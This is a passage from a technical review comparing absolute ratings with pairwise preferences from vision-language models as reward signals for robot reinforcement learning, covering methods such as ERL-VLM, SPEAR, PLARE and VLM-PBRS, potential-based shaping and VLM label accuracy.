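The program sets the boundaries from the number of trajectories that received each rating. Suppose a batch has ten trajectories, and the VLM rated five bad, three average and two good. The program sorts the ten predicted returns and puts the first boundary halfway between the fifth and sixth, and the second halfway between the eighth and ninth. If the sorted returns are 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.65, 0.7, 0.9 and 1, the boundaries are 0.5 and 0.8. The number of trajectories predicted in each class therefore always matches the VLM's ratings, and training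 has to correct which trajectories fall in each class. For the trajectory at 0.6 and k = 10, the probabilities of bad, average and good are about 0.25, 0.55 and 0.20.

The rescaling weakens one objection to pairwise comparisons. For trajectories of equal length, adding a constant to every predicted reward or doubling all of them leaves R unchanged, and therefore the loss. A reward fitted this way, like one fitted to comparisons, has no fixed zero point. A judge can rate two clips as bad, but the fitted reward preserves only that they rank below clips with higher ratings.

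### Two repairs

If a batch contains only bad trajectories, the reward model has no second class to distinguish them from. Early in training the ratings were mostly "bad", so the model learned to predict "bad" for everything. The first fix, stratified sampling with larger weights for the rarer classes, puts every class the VLM has already used in each batch. It therefore has no effect until the VLM rates a trajectory "average" or "good".

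The other repair is for wrong ratings. Luu and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with the mean absolute error (MAE), which adds up the gaps between the predicted probabilities and the label. The label is 1 for the chosen class and 0 for the others, so the sum simplifies:

Loss = [1 − P(chosen class)] + Σ P(other classes) = 2 × [1 − P(chosen class)]

The mean absolute error (MAE) loss can never exceed 2. If the reward model gives the chosen class a probability of 0.01, the MAE loss is 1.98 and the cross-entropy is 4.6. Cross-entropy also gets steeper as the probability falls, while the MAE loss has a constant slope, so a few wrong labels can dominate the fit when training with cross-entropy.

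This may not fully explain the benefit. The class formula published by Luu and colleagues omits k, which is equivalent to setting k = 1. With three classes, no probability can then fall below about 0.125, so a wrong label adds at most about 2.1 to the cross-entropy. If their code matches the formula, the effect of wrong labels on cross-entropy was already fairly limited. They also tried label smoothing, which makes each label slightly less certain, and it didn't help.

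### Results on three kinds of task

Luu and colleagues tested ERL-VLM on three of the MetaWorld tasks and on 20 tasks from ALFRED, a simulated household where an agent moves around and handles objects. The ALFRED tasks took place in kitchens, with instructions such as "Pick up the tomato from the sink". ERL-VLM and RL-VLM-F each had 10,000 VLM queries per MetaWorld task and 1,500 for ALFRED as a whole. Each result is an average over three runs.

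ERL-VLM beat every baseline in six of seven cases, with the ALFRED tasks grouped into four types. RL-VLM-F learned almost nothing on ALFRED, which Luu and colleagues blame on the small budget of about 75 preferences per task. On picking up and putting down objects, ERL-VLM even beat the simulator's own reward for success, probably because ERL-VLM's ratings also gave credit for intermediate steps.

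The researchers also trained a real robot arm from 50 recorded demonstrations per task. The policy trained with ERL-VLM opened a drawer in 60% of attempts, compared with 37% for one trained only on a success reward and 23% for one that imitated the demonstrations. They didn't run a preference method on the robot, so these results can't be used to compare ratings with pairs.

### The repairs or the question

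Ratings without the repairs did clearly worse on MetaWorld, and the MAE loss made the biggest difference. RL-VLM-F kept its original loss in the main comparison, so the rating method had help that the preference method lacked. When Luu and colleagues gave RL-VLM-F the MAE loss too, it improved only slightly. They conclude that ambiguous comparisons may hurt RL-VLM-F more than wrong labels do. Stratified sampling has no obvious equivalent for pairs, which are already balanced. The repairs therefore help explain why ratings worked, but they explain less of the advantage over preferences.

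The ALFRED prompts are a more serious problem for the comparison, because they gave the rating method more labels from the same number of queries. With the rating prompt, the VLM rates every transition in a trajectory, so a single query can return a dozen labels. In one published example, an agent fetched a mug in 12 steps, and the VLM rated ten of them "bad", one "average" and one "good". With the preference prompt, the VLM analyses two trajectories step by step but returns a single answer.

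The rating prompt also defines "average" to include steps that are critical for the goal, such as the target object coming into view. This tells the VLM to reward the agent for finding the object. The preference prompt only asks which trajectory better achieves the goal. A fairer test would include the same hint in both prompts and use the preference prompt to have the VLM compare the trajectories at several points.

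The comparison is cleaner on MetaWorld, where each query covered single images and returned one label. Ratings also had a smaller advantage there, and almost none on Open Drawer.

Using ratings requires choosing how many classes to have. Luu and colleagues tried two, three and four. Two worked best on Sweep Into, where the cube is either in the hole or not, and three worked best on Open Drawer, where the drawer can be partly open. Four did worse on both tasks, probably because the VLM used the extra class inconsistently. They recommend checking the consistency of the ratings before choosing the number of classes for a new task.

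The judge's boundaries between classes also matter. *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) generated ratings for a simulated running robot by dividing the range from zero to an assumed maximum reward into equal classes. With the original loss, the best assumed maximum was 25 for two classes and 20 for six. A VLM's prompt rarely specifies these boundaries, so they are in effect an unstated setting of the method.

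### Bits per label

The claim that preferences carry little information can be checked with arithmetic. A choice between two equally likely answers carries 1 bit, and a choice among three carries log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. When the answers have unequal probabilities pᵢ, the average is lower:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

If 90% of images are bad, 8% average and 2% good, a rating carries about 0.54 bits of information. A comparison can carry a full bit, because the better image is equally likely to come first or second. Ratings can therefore carry less information than comparisons early in training, when most attempts fail.

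Wrong answers reduce the information further. A two-way label that is right with probability p carries at most 1 − H(p) bits. That limit is 0.12 bits at 70% accuracy and 0.28 bits at 80%. Raising accuracy by ten points can therefore more than double the information in a label, which is a bigger effect than adding a third class.

Counting bits leaves out one advantage of ratings, though. With the same 90, 8 and 2 split, 100 ratings give the order of 916 pairs of images, because each image ranks above every image with a lower rating. The same number of comparisons gives the order of 100 pairs directly, plus any that follow from them. Many of the 916 orderings are redundant, but together they place every image on a common scale. The ratings leave another 4,034 pairs tied. Nearly all of these are pairs of bad images, which an agent needs to tell apart when it has just started to learn.

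The clearest evidence for the information argument comes from White and colleagues, who generated both ratings and preferences with a program that had access to the true reward, so neither contained mistakes. On a simulated walking robot, ratings beat preferences when there were five or six rating classes. On a four-legged robot, ratings beat preferences with two or three classes, and adding more worsened the results. Ratings can therefore be more useful than preferences when both are accurate, but only with a suitable number of classes.

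### When comparing beats scoring

Shah, Parekh and colleagues studied this choice with human judges in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014). Scores can be turned into comparisons by sorting them. The researchers point out that this makes scores at least as informative as direct comparisons only if people compare two items by scoring each and checking which score is higher. They tested this with seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. For each task, 100 people either gave numbers or made comparisons, and the researchers then converted the numbers into comparisons.

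| Task | Error when comparing | Error when scoring | Time when comparing | Time when scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Counting spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
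| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

The taglines and search results have no correct answers, so error on those tasks is how often people disagreed. Comparing was more accurate and faster on every task. However, the times are for a whole task, and the people who compared saw the questions in pairs, so they may have given fewer answers.

A comparison can be more accurate and still less useful, because it says nothing about the size of the difference. Shah and colleagues worked out how these effects balance. Suppose judges give n answers about d items, spread evenly. Scores have random errors with standard deviation σ_c, and comparisons have errors with standard deviation σ_o in the judged difference. All true values lie between −B and B. For large n, the smallest average squared error per item that any method can guarantee is

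- for scores: dσ_c²/n
- for comparisons: between 0.0008κ · dσ_o²/n and (5/κ²) · dσ_o²/n, where κ = Φ(2B/σ_o) × [1 − Φ(2B/σ_o)]

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Every expression contains the factor d/n, so which method is better depends on the noise levels, not on the number of labels. As σ_o approaches zero, so does κ, and the upper limit for comparisons grows without bound. The same happens with a VLM that always gives the same answer for a given pair.

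The limits are too far apart to use as a rule. Since κ is at most 1/4, the theorem guarantees that comparisons are better only if scores are at least nine times as noisy, or about 17 times with B = 1 and σ_o = 2. Shah and colleagues instead recommend collecting a few comparisons and scores on items with known values and measuring the noise in each. A robotics team could do this by querying a VLM about images whose true progress the team knows.

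Their own data show the trade-off. When they estimated the actual values from five people's answers, comparisons roughly halved the squared error for city distances, from 0.330 to 0.168. For spelling mistakes, where the two methods were similarly noisy, scores gave a slightly lower error (0.350 against 0.358). Comparisons ranked items better on all three tasks they analysed.

The error also depends on which pairs the judges compare. If the items form two groups linked by a single comparison, the upper limit on the total squared error grows with d³ instead of d². This could happen if an agent's early failures and later successes rarely appear in the same pair. Ratings avoid this problem because they all refer to the same classes. A reward model also reduces it for pairs, since the model can apply what it learns from one image to similar ones, whereas Shah and colleagues estimate each item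 separately.

### The price of a reliable answer

Luu and colleagues count the cost of one query, but a noisy judge may need several to give a reliable answer. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) measured this with two language models as judges of written advice. The correlation between the two judges was 0.36 when they scored each answer separately and 0.71 when they compared answers directly. If one call has reliability r, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average over m calls:

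r_m = mr / [1 + (m − 1)r]

Reaching 0.8 takes about seven calls per answer with separate scores and 1.6 with comparisons. Even if each comparison takes twice as much compute as a score, comparing still takes less than half as much in total. The judges were given text, so the figures for images could be quite different.

With recent VLMs, the accuracy gap between scoring and comparing may be fairly small. *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.5-Flash to score screenshots of news items from 1 to 7 for the emotions they would cause. A scale built from comparisons agreed with human ratings 2.0 to 5.6 points more often, but it pooled five judges while each set of scores came from one, which may explain some of the gap. *When Should Decision Models Compare Candidates?* (2026),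 which tested only one small model, found that scoring candidates separately stayed competitive across five benchmarks, and that letting the model see the other candidates didn't guarantee that it compared them effectively.

Ratings and comparisons can also be combined. *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) treats a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item, so that one model can learn from both kinds of label and estimate the imaginary item's quality from the data. In one simulation, a comparison used eight times as much of the labeling budget as a rating, and the best items counted most. At the largest budget, either kind alone gave a correlation of about 0.6 with the true scores, and a mixture gave over 0.9. The ratings identified the promising items using little of the budget, and the comparisons then separated them. When a comparison and a rating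 used the same amount of the budget and all items counted equally, the mixture had no advantage. For a VLM, a comparison uses closer to two times as much as a rating than eight, so the gain would probably be smaller.

### Choosing pairs the VLM can answer

Supporters of preferences can also try to waste fewer queries. *SPEAR* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to predict whether the VLM will answer or abstain on a given pair. It multiplies the probability of an answer by the information that answer is expected to add to the reward model, then queries the pairs with the highest products. A pair with an expected gain of 0.5 and an 80% chance of an answer (0.40) therefore ranks above one with a gain of 0.9 but only a 20% chance (0.18).

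On a drawer task, SPEAR reduced the share of abstentions to 29.6%, from 55.5% with RL-VLM-F's random pairs. SPEAR reached a 30% success rate after 960 queries, and RL-VLM-F after 1,640. The two methods needed almost the same number of usable answers (676 and 729), so most of the saving came from avoiding abstentions. Total time, including training the extra network, fell from 13.6 hours to 9.1. These results support Luu and colleagues' complaint about wasted queries, but they also show that a preference method can fix much of the problem.

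Wu and colleagues also measured how five VLMs handled similar images. They took pairs of frames from recordings of successful attempts and varied the number of steps between them. When the frames were one to five steps apart, the VLMs abstained 76% of the time, and only 61.5% of their answers were right. At more than 30 steps, they abstained 28% of the time, and 99.7% of their answers were right. VLMs do invent preferences between nearly equal images, as Luu and colleagues say, but their answers are very reliable once the difference is easy to see.

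Across six MetaWorld tasks, SPEAR averaged 88.9% success, against 65.1% for RL-VLM-F with the same VLM. Choosing better pairs explains only part of the gap, because SPEAR also starts training with a reward program written by a VLM and adds extra exploration. To separate the effects, Wu and colleagues ran tests on the drawer task with a simulated judge that copied the VLMs' pattern of mistakes and abstentions. Success was 14.0% with random pairs, 69.7% with pairs chosen only for being easy to answer, and 80.7% with the full selection rule.

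### A return to preferences

Some of the researchers behind ERL-VLM went back to preferences in the same year. Their method, PLARE, appears in *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* and trains a policy directly on 10,000 VLM comparisons of recorded behaviour. It puts the policy itself where the Bradley-Terry model has a reward. Each trajectory gets a total

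S = Σ γᵗ · α · log π(aₜ | sₜ)

where π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy would take the recorded action and α is a scaling constant. The probability of preferring A to B is then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(S(A)) / [exp(S(A)) + exp(λ · S(B))]

where λ adjusts the weight of the rejected trajectory. Training makes the actions in preferred trajectories more likely. This loss works on pairs, so anyone with ratings would first have to convert them into comparisons. A tie counts as half a preference in each direction.

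On four MetaWorld tasks, PLARE averaged 70.0% success, compared with 61.7% for RL-VLM-F trained on the same preferences and 78.3% for the same kind of training with perfect labels. The VLM's preferences were right about 70% of the time on three tasks and 81% on the fourth. PLARE did better on every task when it left out pairs the VLM had called equal. The gain was clearest on sliding a plate into a goal, where success rose from 51.1% to 56.3%. On the other three tasks, the gain was smaller than the variation between runs. The VLM's ties seem to have been too unreliable to use, although a tie should in principle carry information.

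Abstentions were also much rarer than in the SPEAR experiments. The VLM judged only 3% of pairs equal on the drawer task, and between 10% and 36% on the other tasks. PLARE used Gemini, showed it three frames per trajectory, and used recordings in which about half of the attempts succeeded, so clear differences were common. An agent that is still learning produces many more pairs of similar failures. How much abstentions matter therefore depends on the VLM and the data as well as on the question. Neither PLARE nor SPEAR has ERL-VLM among its baselines, so the improved preference methods still haven't been tested directly against the improved ratings.

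## The case that how the judgment is used matters more

Supporters of pairwise preferences and of absolute scores both try to get better judgments from the VLM, while a third group of researchers focuses on how those judgments are used. They argue that an agent can learn the wrong policy even from perfect preferences if it receives the score fitted to them in the wrong form. Using the right form can also keep poor preferences from doing much lasting harm.

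### The constant that preferences leave open

Two reward models that differ by a constant fit the same preferences equally well, so preferences don't determine the zero point of a fitted reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) point out in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that whether the constant matters depends on how episodes end. If every attempt lasts equally long, the constant adds the same amount to every return and doesn't change how policies rank. If reaching the goal ends the episode, a positive constant adds more to slow attempts than to quick ones.

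Suppose a robot can open a drawer in two steps, first to half open and then to fully open, which ends the episode. It could also leave the drawer half open until a limit of 100 steps. Two reward models fit the same preferences equally well:

| | First reward model | Second reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | −1 | 0 |
| Half open | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fully open | 0 | 1 |

Both models give a probability of 0.62 that the open drawer beats the half-open one. Ignoring discounting, an agent trained on the first model gets −0.5 for finishing and −50 for waiting, so it opens the drawer. With the second model, it gets 1.5 for finishing and 50 for waiting, so it never opens the drawer. Discounting at γ = 0.99 reduces the 50 to about 32, still far more than the agent gets for finishing. Both models' rewards stay between −1 and 1, so the tanh output in RL-VLM-F doesn't rule out the second model.

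Absolute scores set the constant, but not necessarily to a useful value. Scores from 0 to 1 look just like the second column, so an agent that receives them at every step has the same reason to stop short of the goal.

Knox and colleagues describe a grid in which an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. If the learned reward is 2 points higher everywhere, the agent gains 1 point per step, so its best policy is to avoid the goal forever. The problem was pronounced in their own experiments. They suspect it is one reason researchers, including Christiano and colleagues, often force all episodes to the same length.

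A year later, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, described the problem in terms of loops, or stretches of behaviour that start and end in the same state. In a task without discounting or chance, the best policy ends the episode if every loop has a negative total reward, but never ends it if any loop has a positive total, because it can repeat that loop forever. Adding a constant c to every reward raises a loop's total by c for each step in the loop, so a large enough constant always makes a loop's total positive.

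As a partial remedy, they also extended each episode past its end with steps that have a reward of 0, and included those steps in the clips to be compared. A clip that finishes early is then compared with one that carries on, so the preferences contain some information about where zero lies. In small grid worlds this moved the learned values closer to the right level, but a bias towards or against ending the episode often remained. The remedy also needs clips, while most of the VLM methods compare single images, and there is no image of the time after an episode.

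### Why a potential cancels

Another solution is to use the fitted number in a place where a constant can't affect the choice of policy. Potential-based shaping, where F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), does this. For a path through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃, the discounted sum of the three shaping rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. The γ²Φ(s₂) terms cancel in the same way, so after T steps only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) is left. The agent can't change Φ(s₀), because it doesn't choose where it starts. It can influence the other term, so the potential of the final state has to be 0. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, note that this also applies to episodes that a time limit cuts off. Otherwise an agent could gain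 by being in a promising-looking position when time runs out.

In the drawer task, let the potential be 0.1 for closed and 0.5 for half open, with γ = 0.99 and a task reward of 1 for opening the drawer fully. The first step, from closed to half open, has a shaping reward of 0.99 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.395. The second step opens the drawer fully and ends the episode, so its shaping reward is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. The discounted total is 0.395 − 0.495 = −0.1, which is −Φ(s₀). If the robot leaves the drawer half open instead, it gets 0.395 once and then −0.005 at every step. With discounting, these losses add up to −0.495 over unlimited time, so the total is again −0.1. The returns of the two policies therefore differ only by the task reward, which the first policy gets and the second doesn't.

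Adding a constant k to the potential of every non-final state changes this total by −k for every policy, so the constant that preferences leave undetermined no longer affects which policy is best.

The cancellation also prevents an agent from raising its return by going in loops. *Reinforcement Learning*, an overview from 2024, gives the example of a football-playing agent with an extra reward for touching the ball. It may learn to touch the ball, move away and touch it again instead of trying to win. With a potential, the agent loses the bonus when it moves away. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, adds that single steps in a loop can still have positive shaping rewards.

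### Weak labels alongside a true reward

Müller and Kudenko applied this idea to VLM preferences in a method called VLM-PBRS. They fit a reward model r to preferences between pairs of images, as in RL-VLM-F, and turn its output into a potential:

Φ(s) = 0.9 × sigmoid(r(s)), or 0 if s is a final state

The sigmoid function converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and the factor of 0.9 keeps the potential below the task reward of 1. If reaching the goal ends the episode, the last shaping reward subtracts at most 0.9, so the agent still gets at least 0.1 for that step.

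They wanted to know whether small, cheap VLMs would be good enough. They used Ovis2, with 16 billion parameters, for four MetaWorld tasks and Qwen3-VL, with 8 billion, for three tasks in a simulated kitchen called Franka Kitchen. Both are open models that run on a single graphics card. The VLM labelled 20 pairs every 4,000 steps, or about 5,000 pairs in a run of a million steps. Using 10 or 40 pairs each time made little difference, but 5 was too few.

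The simulator gave a reward of 1 at every step when the object was in its goal position, and 0 otherwise. Müller and Kudenko compared this reward alone, the same reward with the VLM potential, the same reward with the output of RL-VLM-F added directly, and a detailed hand-written reward. They ran each version five times per task. All episodes had a fixed length, so the undetermined constant did not affect the results.

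Many runs never found the goal with the simulator's reward alone. Runs with VLM-PBRS did better on every task, and they learned to press a button even faster than runs with the hand-written reward. Directly adding the RL-VLM-F reward worked about as well as VLM-PBRS for opening a window and a microwave, but it led to worse policies for pressing the button, turning on a stove burner and flipping a light switch.

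Label accuracy alone doesn't explain this pattern. The VLM's preferences were right 70% of the time on the burner task, where using them directly did harm, and only 55% of the time on the window task, where it helped. The comparison is rough because the two tasks used different VLMs and simulators, but it fits the view that how the labels are used matters as well as their quality.

Müller and Kudenko say that wrong labels gave the agent false incentives. The cancellation theorem may only partly explain why the potential avoided them. They list the same 0-to-1 output for both reward models, so with direct use a step at the goal earned at least 1 and a step elsewhere at most 1. Staying away from the goal would then rarely have been the best policy. More likely, agents got stuck before they found the goal. If an arm hovering near the button has a high fitted reward, direct use rewards the agent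 at every step it hovers. The potential rewards it once for getting there, then gives it a small penalty for each step it stays.

### From perfect labels to entirely wrong ones

Müller and Kudenko tested how much label quality matters by replacing the VLM with a program that had access to the true state of a door-opening task. The program chose the image with the door closer to its goal or, if the door hadn't moved between the two, the one with the gripper closer to the handle. It then flipped each label with a fixed probability. They ran the experiment 20 times at each accuracy level.

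More accurate labels led to faster learning, with clear gains from 60% accuracy upwards. Even when every label was wrong, the agent eventually learned to open the door, because it still received the true reward. Confusingly, the paper says that runs with labels below 50% accuracy tended to do worse than the simulator's reward alone early in training, but also that all the VLM-PBRS runs beat it. Both can be true only if the low-accuracy runs started behind and later overtook it. Müller and Kudenko suggest that even a misleading potential may have made the agent explore more.

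The 60% figure probably makes weak VLMs look better than they are. The program made its mistakes at random, and a reward model can average out random mistakes. If 60% of the labels for a kind of pair favour the better image, the fitted rewards still have the right order. A VLM tends to repeat mistakes on similar images, or to favour one position in the prompt, as Ovis2 did. More labels of the same kind don't correct these errors. On the drawer-opening and door-opening tasks, where the real VLM's labels were no better than chance, VLM-PBRS improved only slightly on the simulator's reward.

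The choice of loss also made little difference in Müller and Kudenko's experiments. Mean absolute error, which had helped Luu and colleagues with ratings, performed about as well as cross-entropy.

### What the guarantee requires

The guarantee depends on a correct task reward, and Wang and colleagues designed RL-VLM-F for tasks that don't have one. Without a task reward, every policy has the same return, −Φ(s₀), so the agent has no reason to prefer any of them. A potential can help an agent find the goal, but the task reward has to define it. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) notes that returns are also equal among finite attempts that miss the goal when the only reward is for reaching it.

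The experiments therefore show that potential-based shaping is a safer way to add a VLM's judgment to a reward that is already correct, not that VLM-PBRS can replace RL-VLM-F. A success signal may take one line of code in a simulator, but on a real robot someone may have to add a sensor or ask a VLM whether the task is done. If the VLM answers wrongly, shaping won't correct the mistake.

The guarantee also says nothing about how fast the agent learns. In their 2025 paper, Müller and Kudenko gave an agent in a 25-by-25 grid the best potential possible, the true value of every state. With initial value estimates of 1 or −1, the agent still hadn't learned a good route after 100,000 steps, while with estimates close to 0 it learned quickly. Very small improvements can also get the wrong sign. If the potential rises by δ, the shaping reward is negative whenever

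δ < Φ(s) × (1 − γ) / γ

With γ = 0.99 and a potential of 0.8, the shaping reward is negative if the potential rises by less than about 0.008 in one step. A robot that opens a drawer very slowly could therefore receive a penalty at every step.

VLM-PBRS also keeps updating its potential as new labels arrive. Müller and Kudenko recompute the shaping rewards of all stored experience after each update. Bahrpeyma explains that this preserves the best policies as long as both terms of F come from the same version of the potential. But the agent then faces a series of slightly different problems, and the theorem doesn't cover how well it learns while its rewards keep changing.

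### Two rewards from the same labels

Chen and colleagues use the preferences differently. Their method, VLM-AR3L, needs no task reward. Its state reward works like the one in RL-VLM-F. Its transition reward comes from a second model fitted to the same preferences. This model uses one network to convert each of two images into 128 numbers, then estimates the probability that the first image is better.

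During training, the second model compares the current image with the one from 16 steps earlier, because consecutive images often look almost the same. It does this twice. Let p⁺ be its probability that the current image is better when that image comes first, and p⁻ its probability that the earlier image is better when the earlier one comes first. The transition reward is

- +1 if p⁺ > τ and p⁻ < 1 − τ
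- −1 if p⁻ > τ and p⁺ < 1 − τ
- 0 otherwise

Chen and colleagues set the threshold τ to 0.52. If p⁺ is 0.60 and p⁻ is 0.45, the reward is +1. If p⁻ is instead 0.55, the reward is 0 because the model favours whichever image comes first. With a threshold this close to 0.5, the check mostly filters out contradictions rather than doubtful answers. The check may also correct a bias from training, which counts an abstention as a vote for the first image. Performance dropped noticeably when Chen and colleagues removed the check.

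The agent receives the average of the state reward and the transition reward, both scaled to the same range. Chen and colleagues argue that state rewards are unstable because the reward model constantly has to fit new observations into its ordering. They plotted the rewards for one expert demonstration after 512,000 and 942,000 training steps. The state reward changed a lot between the two, while the running total of the transition reward was more consistent.

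A simpler way to get a transition reward would be to subtract one state reward from another. Chen and colleagues tried this, and it did worse than the separate model. They blame noise in the state rewards. For consecutive observations, there is also a mathematical reason not to expect much from it:

r(s′) − r(s) = [γr(s′) − r(s)] + (1 − γ)r(s′)

The expression in square brackets is potential-based shaping, which doesn't affect which policy is best in a task that continues indefinitely. The remaining term is the original state reward, divided by 100 if γ = 0.99. Subtraction can therefore make learning easier or harder, but it doesn't change the agent's goal. A separately trained transition model can represent goals that no state reward can.

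### RingWorld and Minecraft

Chen and colleagues built a small task called RingWorld to demonstrate such a goal. The agent has to keep moving clockwise around a closed loop. If the loop has four positions, a state reward would need position 2 to be better than 1, 3 better than 2, 4 better than 3, and 1 better than 4, which is impossible. The agent with a state reward failed, while the one with a transition reward learned the task.

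This limit of state rewards applies to goals that consist of a way of moving. Opening a drawer or folding a cloth instead has an end state, so the states can be ordered. A state reward could also express "keep moving clockwise" if the observation included the agent's velocity.

Minecraft is a more realistic test. Chen and colleagues used Gemini-2.0-Flash, the most accurate VLM they had tried, to label pairs for both RL-VLM-F and their own method. They compared both methods with a detailed hand-written reward and a simple reward for success.

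| Task | VLM-AR3L | RL-VLM-F | Hand-written reward | Reward for success only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fight a spider | 85% | 53% | 99% | 84% |
| Milk a cow | 95% | 50% | 38% | 37% |
| Shear a sheep | 70% | 47% | 67% | 47% |
| Hunt a cow | 52% | 29% | 58% | 15% |

VLM-AR3L beat RL-VLM-F on all four tasks, but each method was run with only three seeds, and the results for RL-VLM-F varied widely between them. The spreads that Chen and colleagues call standard errors look more like standard deviations. For example, they report 0.67 ± 0.47 for three runs on a simpler task, which matches the mean and standard deviation of two successes and one failure. The number of test episodes is also unclear. They report five per policy, but the 95% success rate for milking a cow has a spread of zero, which means every seed scored exactly 95%, and that is impossible with five episodes.

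The two methods also used different image networks in Minecraft, at least for the transition model. Chen and colleagues ran a cleaner test, in which the agent received only the state reward, only the transition reward, or both, while the VLM's question and labels stayed the same. State rewards worked better in tasks with a clear measure of progress, transition rewards worked better in long or visually ambiguous tasks, and the combination was best or close to best in most tasks. This is good evidence that how the labels are used matters in its own right.

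How a VLM's judgments are used doesn't necessarily matter more than their quality. When Chen and colleagues kept the method the same but changed the VLM, success at milking a cow was 95% with Gemini, 81% with Phi-3.5 and 43% with MiniCPM-o 2.6. That range is as wide as the gap between VLM-AR3L and RL-VLM-F. On moving a glass of water, success fell from 100% with Gemini to 33% with Phi-3.5. Without a true task reward to correct it, the agent depends heavily on the VLM's answers.

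Distillation also helped. With Phi-3.5 as the VLM, the trained transition model worked better than asking the VLM about progress at every step, and it needed about one-twentieth as many queries.

### Going round in circles

The freedom that makes RingWorld learnable also creates a weakness. Imagine three situations in the drawer task:

- A: the drawer is 40% open and the gripper is on the handle.
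- B: the drawer is 45% open and the gripper is 5 centimetres away.
- C: the drawer is 50% open and the gripper is 10 centimetres away.

Suppose a VLM misses a 5-percentage-point difference in the drawer's position but detects a 10-point one. It prefers A to B and B to C because the gripper is closer, but it prefers C to A because the drawer is further open. A transition model that learns these preferences gives +1 each for moving from C to B, from B to A, and from A to C. The robot can collect 3 points per round by moving the drawer back and forth without opening it fully. The two-way check doesn't prevent this, because each answer can be the same in both orders.

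A single fitted state potential makes this impossible. It assigns one number to each situation, so the changes around the loop add up to zero:

[Φ(B) − Φ(C)] + [Φ(A) − Φ(B)] + [Φ(C) − Φ(A)] = 0

If all three pairs are equally common in the data, the Bradley-Terry model fits these contradictory preferences best by giving A, B and C the same value. The reward is then flat across the three, so it gives the agent no guidance but also nothing to exploit.

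A transition reward of +1 or −1 can go wrong even if the preferences are perfectly consistent, because it ignores the size of a change. Suppose a robot opens a drawer slowly over 40 steps, slams it shut in one, and repeats this. Each image is compared with the one 16 steps before. In every round after the first, 25 comparisons show progress and 16 show a setback, for a total of +9. A robot that opens the drawer and leaves it open soon gets 0 per step, so with the transition reward alone, repeatedly opening and slamming the drawer is the better policy.

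The state reward in VLM-AR3L discourages this because it is highest when the drawer stays open. That may be part of why the combination did well. Chen and colleagues don't report any agent exploiting a loop.

Their hand-written rewards for the cow and sheep tasks have a similar flaw. The agent gets a small reward whenever it moves closer to the animal but no penalty for moving away, so it can earn more by repeatedly stepping back and approaching again. The reward of 10 for success reduces this incentive, and Chen and colleagues don't say whether any agent did it. The hand-written reward for the spider task has no such term, and it reached 99%. VLM-AR3L may therefore have beaten the human-designed rewards on milking and shearing partly because of how those rewards handle movement.

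## Are comparisons more accurate and consistent than scores?

Noise, inconsistency and unreliability are different faults, though critics who attribute them to absolute scores often use the words interchangeably. Some of these faults harm a reward model far more than others, and comparisons can have all of them too.

### Four kinds of fault

Suppose a VLM judges pictures of a drawer that is 20%, 50% or 80% open.

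| Fault | Example with scores | Example with comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | The half-open drawer gets 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5 in three calls | The VLM picks the wider opening in eight calls out of ten |
| Systematic error | The VLM takes off 0.3 whenever the gripper covers the handle | The VLM always picks the picture with the gripper on the handle |
| Poor calibration | The three drawers get 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80 | The VLM reports 95% confidence but is right 70% of the time |
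| Inconsistency | The 50% drawer outscores the 80% drawer, but loses when the VLM compares them | The VLM prefers A to B, B to C and C to A |

More data reduces random error but not systematic error. Poorly calibrated scores can still rank outcomes correctly. If a model scores a drawer at 0.70 when barely open, 0.75 when partly open and 0.80 when open widest, the agent still gets the most reward for the widest opening, but a program that treats 0.7 as success would accept the barely open drawer.

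Inconsistency is the one fault that a team can measure without knowing the right answers. The team can repeat a query, check the scores against the preferences, or look for circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. Scores can't be circular, which is one advantage they have over comparisons. But a consistent VLM isn't necessarily accurate. One that always answers "the first image" will give the same answer when a query is repeated, whatever the images show.

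### Accuracy on ten tasks

Label accuracy is the share of a VLM's preferences that agree with the task's true progress. It combines random and systematic error in one figure. Chen and colleagues measured it on the ten tasks they used to test VLM-AR3L, with 100 pairs of images per task. The second image was better than the first in 50 of those pairs, and worse or no different in the rest.

| Model | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy | Tasks at exactly 0.50 |
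|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0 |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.50 | 0.76 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny | 0.50 | 0.85 | 5 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 0.32 | 0.69 | 4 |
| Gemma-3-12b | 0.50 | 0.54 | 7 |
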